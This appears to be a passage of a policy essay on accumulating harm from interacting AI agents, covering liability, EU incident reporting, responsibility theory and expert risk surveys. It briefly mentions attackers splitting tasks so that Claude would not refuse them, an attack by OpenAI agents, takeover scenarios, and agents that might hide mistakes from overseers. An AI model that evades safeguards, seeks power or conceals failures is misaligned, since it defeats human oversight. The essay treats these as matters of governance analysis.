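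Another option is *market-share liability*, which the California Supreme Court introduced in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy could not find out which company had made the pills. The court allowed claims against companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its share unless it proved it had not made the pills.

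This would not help the patient, because the companies involved are known and the injury came from three agents doing different jobs. The purchasing agents are a closer match, especially if they run on the same model. A small supplier that lost \$1 million could in principle claim \$2,000 from each of the 500 firms.

Market-share liability was designed for cases where the culprit is unknown. It would not give a supplier that loses business a claim if nobody had done anything unlawful. The women who sued over DES claimed that every manufacturer had sold a defective drug, whereas firms don't break the law by choosing a cheaper supplier. US courts also tend not to award damages for purely financial losses caused by carelessness.

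### Incident reporting in the European Union

Incident reports can alert authorities to a problem long before a court decides who should pay. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report any serious incident to the national authority of the country where it occurred. A provider is usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name.

The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the current wording. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

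- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Providers must report an incident as soon as they establish a causal link between it and the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after they learn of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two for critical infrastructure. They can send an incomplete report first. They must then investigate, and they must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

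If the ambulance case happened in the EU, X would probably have to report it, because the Act lists emergency dispatch as a high-risk use. But X might examine its own agent, find that it ranked the summary correctly, and conclude that the agent did not cause the injury. Y and Z sell general tools that may not count as high-risk. Reporting is partly meant to help authorities notice problems, but it relies on a provider first tracing the problem to its own system.

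Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, make a similar criticism of the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73. They argue that the guidance assumes one system, one occurrence and one cause. They want it to mention interactions between systems and harm that builds up over many events, and to let users, researchers and whistleblowers report incidents too.

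One of their examples is a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which the attackers split their work for Claude into tasks that looked harmless. This example doesn't fit Article 73 well, because the European Commission (2025) wrote the draft guidance for high-risk systems and noted that a separate duty, in Article 55, covers general-purpose models with systemic risk.

Despite the criticism of the guidance, the Act itself partly covers interactions between AI systems. It counts harm that a system leads to indirectly. Providers must also monitor their high-risk systems after selling them and, "where relevant", analyse how those systems interact with other AI systems. X should therefore look at what Y's and Z's agents sent it, although X largely decides what is relevant.

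Better guidance would do little about the purchasing agents. The Act doesn't list buying supplies as a high-risk use, and a supplier's loss of customers probably isn't a serious incident under it. The 500 firms could increase their agents' combined authority tenfold without anyone having to file a report.

### When the reporting duty starts

Fernández Ashman and colleagues expected the reporting rules to apply from August 2026. The EU then amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as emergency dispatch, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

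Sources differ on whether this also postponed incident reporting. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates for reporting too. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* (2026) lists the reporting duty as in force since August 2, 2026.

The amended text shows how both readings arose. The Omnibus postponed most of Chapter III, but Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it formally started to apply in August 2026. However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III. The Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when those rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

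X would probably have no duty to report an incident with a dispatch agent that it sells today. This could remain true after December 2027 if X didn't significantly change the agent's design. But an agent intended for a public ambulance service would have to comply by August 2030.

The delay gives the Commission time to respond to the criticism, and Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft after the Omnibus. Under the amended Act, some reports also go straight to the Commission's AI Office, mainly when one company developed both the system and the model behind it. National authorities must pass the other reports on to the Commission. An official who reads reports from many countries might notice that they involve the same model, a pattern no single provider could see.

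### Can a group avoid sharing responsibility?

Some overlap in responsibility comes from how a group makes decisions, so better records would not remove it. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, call an agent responsible for an outcome if, at some point along the way, it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. In symbols, agent $a$ is responsible for the outcome at the end point $n$ if

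$$\text{Anc}(n) \cap \text{win}_a\big(\text{Alt} \setminus \{\ell(n)\}\big) \neq \varnothing$$

Here, $\text{Anc}(n)$ is the set of points on the path to $n$, including $n$ itself. $\text{Alt}$ is the set of possible decisions, and $\ell(n)$ is the decision the group reached. The condition holds if at least one point on the path is in $\text{win}_a(\ldots)$, the set of all points from which agent $a$ could have guaranteed a different decision. Responsibility is diffuse if at least two agents are responsible for the same outcome.

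Naumov and Tao's example is how a US bill becomes law. They treat Congress as one agent and ignore the larger majority it needs to override a veto.

| What happens | Is Congress responsible? | Is the President responsible? |
|---|---|---|
| Congress rejects the bill | Yes | No |
| Congress passes it and the President signs | Yes | No, because Congress could have overridden a veto |
| The President vetoes it and Congress overrides the veto | Yes | No |
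| The President vetoes it and Congress lets it die | Yes | Yes, because signing would have made it law |

Responsibility is diffuse in the last case. Naumov and Tao proved that a decision process with two agents can rule out diffuse responsibility only if one of them is a *dictator*, which can secure any of the possible decisions from the start regardless of what the other does. With more agents, the process must be an *elected dictatorship*, in which every path reaches a point where one agent can choose any of the options. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. For example, Congress is a dictator in this model because it can reject any bill or override any veto, but responsibility can still be diffuse.

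In the proof, whoever makes the last real choice is responsible because they could have chosen differently. Anyone who could have ruled out the same result earlier is responsible too. To prevent this overlap, nobody may rule out any option until one agent chooses among all of them. With two agents, the process becomes a contest for that final choice. One player can always force a win in a finite game where the players take turns, see every move and can't tie, so that agent is the dictator.

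Suppose a purchasing manager proposes a higher spending limit and a finance director must approve it. If the increase goes ahead, both are responsible, because either could have stopped it. The firm could make only one of them responsible by letting that person decide alone, but it would lose a useful check. Responsibility can be diffuse in this sense without either person feeling less responsible.

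The theorem covers only decisions that agents make one after another, each knowing all the earlier choices. Naumov and Tao note that a majority vote by paper ballot has neither a dictator nor diffuse responsibility. But with three or more voters, the vote avoids diffuse responsibility because nobody is responsible under the definition, since no voter can guarantee a different result.

The 500 purchasing firms are in much the same position as those voters. No single firm could have kept the combined limit below \$50 million, so by this definition none is responsible for exceeding it. Chockler and Halpern's measure would still give each firm a small score, which seems closer to how we would judge them.

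### Naming an owner in advance

Companies and legislators can decide beforehand who will answer for a group of agents. Anita Srinivasan suggests that the law might presume the coordinating agent's developer is responsible. Under that presumption, the patient would know to sue X, and X would have a reason to check its agent's partners, keep logs, and ask Y and Z to agree to cover losses their agents cause.

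Naming an owner can also create a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure despite having little control over it. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was at fault for streaming a television show on a phone, but federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture and its poor oversight of its drivers.

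The EU's database of high-risk systems has a similar weakness. It must name the people who are responsible for registering a system and can legally represent the company. Such a person is easy to find after an incident but might have had no say in how the system worked.

Liability prevents harm only if the liable owner can reduce the risk. Suppose a group of agents has a 5% chance each year of causing a \$1 million loss, and checks costing \$20,000 would reduce this to 1% (invented figures). An owner who must pay for the loss will order the checks if they can, because the checks reduce the expected loss from \$50,000 to \$10,000. If the owner can't order them, the expected loss stays at \$50,000. The victim is still compensated, but liability hasn't made the harm any less likely.

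It may therefore make sense for a company to pay for harm and for an employee it names to be responsible for preventing it. The company can spread a loss across its business or insure against it, although Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that some insurers want to exclude AI liabilities caused by systemic risks. The employee should be able to see what all the company's agents are doing and stop them, and should answer only for the use of that power. The safety lead in the experiments with Claude coding teams had this kind of control because it could change any file.

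A legislature could make a regulator responsible for the 500 purchasing firms as a group by giving it the power to cap their combined limits. The regulator would then need to see every firm's limit, and if it set the cap too low, the firms would lose savings that had so far harmed nobody.

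## Do experts, developers and regulators in fact underrate the risk?

A regulator would probably cap the purchasing agents' combined limits only if it expected the agents to do serious harm. If regulators, developers and experts underestimate that harm, there should be signs of it. Their forecasts might turn out too low, the risk might get little research and news coverage for how severe experts judge it to be, or safety tests might leave it out.

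### Forecasts that turn out too low

A record of past forecasts would be the most direct evidence, although one surprise proves little. Suppose experts gave each of 20 possible harms from groups of AI agents a 5% chance of happening by 2030 (invented figures). If they were right and the harms were independent, there would be a 64% chance of at least one happening but only a 1.6% chance of four or more, so four would strongly suggest that the experts' probabilities were too low.

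Nobody can score forecasts about slow accumulation yet, because the years they cover have not passed. The OpenAI staff who let a test continue in June 2026 underrated a warning sign, but that was a single decision about one company's agents, and it went wrong within weeks.

### How 272 experts rated the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a Delphi study to compare 24 AI risks. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their answers. The study surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed every round.

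One of the 24 categories was multi-agent risks, which include conflict and collusion between agents, failures that spread from one agent to another, and new security weaknesses. Experts rated severity only for risks they claimed to know about. More experts claimed expertise in multi-agent risks (109) than in cyberattacks and weapons (84), so the topic was not obscure among them.

Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (level 1) to catastrophic (level 5). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than \$100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy. A risk's mean severity is

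$$\bar{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the average probability that experts gave to level $k$. Risks with the same mean can differ in their chance of catastrophe, as the five highest-rated risks show. These figures assume that governments and organisations take no additional measures.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
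| Competitive dynamics between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Multi-agent risks ranked below these five, so their mean severity was at most 3.44. They were also not among the five risks experts chose most often when naming up to three that worried them most.

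Even so, the experts did not dismiss multi-agent risks. In a scenario where governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, they still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Multi-agent risks were not among the five that exceeded 10%, so their average rating was between 5% and 10%.

An estimate of a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe within five years shows serious concern, and it may be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Only 163 of the 826 experts whose invitations the researchers could track completed the survey, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to take part. Forecasters in earlier tournaments gave probabilities of 0.01–0.35% by 2030, but they were judging much larger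 catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths, so the figures are not directly comparable.

The experts may have rated slow harms in particular too low. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts may find it easier to picture the study's severity levels for security-related harms than for gradual social and economic change, though they did not test whether this affected the ratings. The ratings also covered only five years, so if the market's dependence on purchasing agents caused damage in 2033, that damage would not count, however large it was.

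### Where slow accumulation fits

The study's rating for multi-agent risks does not measure how seriously experts take accumulation. The growth in the purchasing agents' authority, for example, would fall under several of the study's categories, which experts rated very differently.

| Category in the Delphi study | Part of the purchasing example that fits | How experts rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Power centralisation | The supplier of the agents' shared model gains influence over who can sell | Fourth for severity, second among top concerns |
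| Overreliance and unsafe use | Firms can no longer buy supplies without agents | 20th for severity, eighth among top concerns |
| Loss of human agency | Managers hand over their decisions | Outside the top five on both |
| Multi-agent risks | Agents affect each other and may fail together | Outside the top five on both |

An expert could therefore worry a great deal about dependence on agents and still rate multi-agent risks low. The high rating for power centralisation suggests that experts already take part of the problem seriously. But that category mainly concerns owners of powerful AI who gain at other people's expense, and the purchasing agents could gain authority without giving any one owner much more power.

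The experts disagreed most about catastrophes. Their typical estimates of harm were close to the middle of the scale, but they differed sharply over how likely the worst level was, especially for risks with no historical record. Their comments on multi-agent risks were similarly divided. One expected people to lose track of millions of agents while depending on them too heavily to switch them off. Another thought that proper controls on deployed systems could prevent agents from coordinating cyberattacks, and that greater transparency would help people understand agents that invent their own languages.

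They also disagreed about responsibility, for example about whether companies that supply computing power and data should answer for multi-agent risks. Saeri and colleagues think more data would not settle this disagreement, because it depends on how much weight people give to distant causes.

### Attention from researchers and journalists

AI ethics and AI safety could also both overlook risks that accumulate slowly. AI ethics has mostly studied injustice and harms that people already experience, while AI safety has mostly tried to anticipate dangers from more capable systems. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers from the two fields, collected by July 2025. It used a language model to score how much each paper discussed the other field and how far it combined ideas from both. By these scores, 95.4% of papers were disengaged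 from the other field, and only 59 (1.7%) built substantial connections between the two.

This is good evidence that papers in each field rarely discuss the other, but it only weakly suggests that the fields neglect multi-agent risk. A paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, so a specialised paper about one training method could score lowest even if the other field was irrelevant to its topic. A count of papers about harms from many agents or operators would be more informative.

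Even that count alone could not show that the risk receives too little attention. If the risk accounted for 4% of expected harm but only 2% of papers, it might deserve more study. But if researchers could do little to reduce it, their extra work might achieve more elsewhere. The Delphi study can't settle this because its questions did not cover how easily each risk could be reduced.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave journalists a reason to write about groups of agents. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), published on July 27, connected the attack to the Delphi study. But it described the attacker as "an OpenAI model" and opened with a 20% chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm that could kill millions of people. In the study, a huge financial loss with no deaths could also count as a catastrophe. The reference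 to a single model is more understandable, because investigators had not yet published their count of the agents.

The study's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, likewise names only the five most severe risks among its main findings, so someone who read only the headlines would learn about weapons and power but not about interacting agents.

An article and a website can't show whether attention rose after July, or where it went. To find out, someone would have to count articles about AI risk before and after the attack, and separate the ones about sudden attacks by groups of agents from the ones about slow growth in authority. Coverage of both could rise while the share about slow growth fell. For example, if monthly articles about attacks rose from 10 to 200 and those about slow growth rose from 5 to 10, the share about slow growth would fall from 33% to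 about 5%.

### What developers and regulators check

When developers release a model, they usually publish a *system card*, which describes how they tested it. The number of cards with multi-agent tests would be only a rough guide to how seriously developers take accumulation, because it would include cards that test only performance, such as whether five agents search the web faster than one. A test for accumulation would have to run for much longer and involve agents with different operators.

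Developers' staff do study groups of agents, as in Shen and colleagues' experiments, but the teams of agents in those experiments stopped after delivering a proposal or a program. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart, so it learned about their group behaviour in the Hugging Face attack by accident.

A gap in these tests doesn't necessarily mean that developers think the risk is small. Before release, a developer can't observe how 500 customers will raise their agents' spending limits over five years. It could watch for this afterwards, but it would pay for the extra precautions while most of the benefits went to others. Saeri and colleagues describe this as a collective-action problem. Developers could therefore estimate the risk correctly and still do too little about it.

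After a meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including developers and government safety institutes, set out priorities for AI safety research. They called for adversarial tests of several agents working together and for monitoring groups of agents after release to detect coordinated misuse. They also made the stability of multi-agent systems one of ten principles for managing agents, but considered the methods for achieving it less mature than those for some of the other principles. This counts against the view that experts and officials have overlooked interacting agents. Still, monitoring for coordinated misuse could easily miss the purchasing agents, since no one is misusing them.

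Regulators also seem more aware of the problem than their rules reflect. The Australian government paid for Reid and colleagues' study of multi-agent systems, yet the EU's reporting duties would not cover the growth in the purchasing agents' authority. Experts in the Delphi study put the chance of a catastrophe from governance failure, which includes rules that don't keep up with AI, at about 14% by 2030 without additional measures. This is evidence that experts expect poor preparation, but not that regulators underestimate the probability of harm.

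### Would slow harm leave time to correct it?

People may overlook accumulating harm today and still have years to correct it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did, because organisations and institutions adapt slowly, which will give people time to learn from problems and respond. However, they also think that if AI is a normal technology, problems such as inequality and concentrated power matter far more than the catastrophes that worry many AI safety researchers. Their argument therefore gives more reason to doubt a sudden disaster than to ignore diffuse harm.

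The opposite concern is *gradual disempowerment*, in which people slowly lose influence over society. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that power is widely spread today partly because economies, states and cultures need human labour, thought and consent. Strikes, consumer choices and votes may lose some of their force as AI replaces people.

People can hand over decisions without losing control for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people may keep the right to decide, other ways to do the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss of control has to explain why all of these would fail.

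The time available for correction depends on how quickly it becomes harder. Suppose that the purchasing firms must rebuild their human buying departments within ten years or lose the ability to do so (the figures are invented). Rebuilding takes one year if they start now, and six months longer for every year they wait. If they start after $t$ years, they will finish in time only if

$$t + (1 + 0.5t) \leq 10$$

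This gives $t \leq 6$. If the process takes ten years, they have six years to start rebuilding, and a warning in the seventh year would come too late. If rebuilding always took one year, they could wait nine years.

The speed of AI progress also matters only relative to how fast people improve their controls. Sienicki and Sienicki use the term *capability–control gap* for the difference between what AI systems can do and what people can control. They add that a widening gap doesn't prove danger, because the controls may have started with plenty of margin.

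Another objection is that people could ask capable, loyal AI systems to warn them if they were losing power. This might work well for an individual firm. But if each purchasing manager asked whether to raise a limit, an honest agent could correctly answer that it would save the firm money. To protect the market, someone would also have to ask about all 500 firms together and be able to act on the answer.

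### Is a sudden takeover the greater danger?

Some researchers worry more about a takeover, in which a capable AI system with harmful goals deliberately seizes control. If a takeover is more likely than accumulation or would do more damage, it may deserve more money and attention.

The Delphi study gives only limited support for a large difference. One of its categories was AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals, including by seeking power. Experts gave this category a 9% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 with practical measures in place, close to the 5–10% for multi-agent risks. Without those measures, they gave it about 17%. The comparison is rough because these categories are broader than takeover and accumulation.

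The distinction is also less sharp than it sounds. One expert in the study worried less about a sudden advance by a single system than about many connected agents that divide up work and act faster than people can follow. Such agents could deliberately take control even if no single agent carried out most of the takeover.

A risk can be underrated without being the greatest one. If people put the chance of serious harm from accumulation at 2% when the evidence supports 5%, they underrate it, whatever the chance of a takeover. The two dangers compete for money and staff, but some precautions would help with both. A register of what each agent can spend and access would show slow growth in either, and it might also reveal a system that was collecting access for a takeover.

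### A separate risk or an amplifier?

Another expert in the Delphi study described multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks" than a particular risk. This is a serious objection to ranking them as a separate category. Suppose interacting agents raise the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack from 10% to 14%. If experts have already included those four percentage points in their rating for cyberattacks, adding them again under multi-agent risks would count the same harm twice.

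But an amplifier can matter more than any single risk it amplifies. If ten different catastrophes each have a 10% chance of happening, the expected number of catastrophes is one. If interacting agents raise each chance to 12%, the expected number rises to 1.2, whether or not the catastrophes tend to happen together. That increase of 0.2 is twice the 0.1 that each catastrophe originally contributed.

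Testers can easily miss these increases if each risk has its own team and every team tests agents one at a time. The objection is therefore a better reason to change how developers test for cyberattacks or fraud than to ignore interaction between agents.

The objection applies less well to the purchasing agents. They could harm small suppliers even without an attack, a fraud or any other initial danger for their interaction to amplify. The firms' dependence on the agents might make an unrelated failure worse, but the suppliers would lose customers directly because many agents made similar choices.

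### What silence can prove

The claim that the risk is underestimated can also become impossible to refute. If critics find no sign of trouble, a believer can reply that the risk is hidden. A believer can also treat experts' calm as evidence that they underestimate the risk, and their worry as confirmation of the danger.

The auditor who doubled the odds of a hazard after each warning sign can treat silence in the same way. After a year without warning signs, $S$, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of the hazard, $H$, by

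$$\frac{P(S \mid H)}{P(S \mid \text{not } H)}$$

If a quiet year is equally likely with and without the hazard, this fraction is 1, and the probability of the hazard does not change. A lack of warning signs is therefore only weak evidence that a hard-to-see risk is small, but being hard to see is not evidence that a risk is large.

The table uses invented figures and starts from a 5% chance that the purchasing agents are hazardous. Each year is independent of the others once we know whether the hazard is real.

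| Chance of a quiet year if the hazard is real | Chance of a quiet year if it isn't | Probability of the hazard after one quiet year | After ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 80% | 90% | 4.5% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 5.5% | 12.0% |

The middle row is probably the most common case, since real hazards usually cause at least a few more visible problems than harmless systems do. In that case, ten quiet years should be fairly reassuring. Quiet years count as a warning, as in the last row, only if the hazard makes visible problems rarer. This could happen if agents hid the small mistakes that ordinary software makes, like the systems Christiano imagined that learn to make things look prosperous. But anyone who argues this needs separate evidence of hiding, such as agents' reports that don't match the firms' bank records.

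If experts would be equally calm about a harmless system and a well-hidden hazard, we can't tell from their calm which one they face. To show that they underrate the risk, a critic would need evidence of its size that doesn't come from their opinions.

A hidden risk may still be worth investigating, particularly if a test costs little. Suppose all 500 firms switch off their agents for a week, and that this would cause serious shortages nine times out of ten if the firms were dangerously dependent on the agents, and never otherwise. If there were no shortages, the probability of dangerous dependence would fall from 5% to about 0.5%. Those who think the risk is underrated would then have to lower their estimate, unless they had explained before the test why it would miss the problem.
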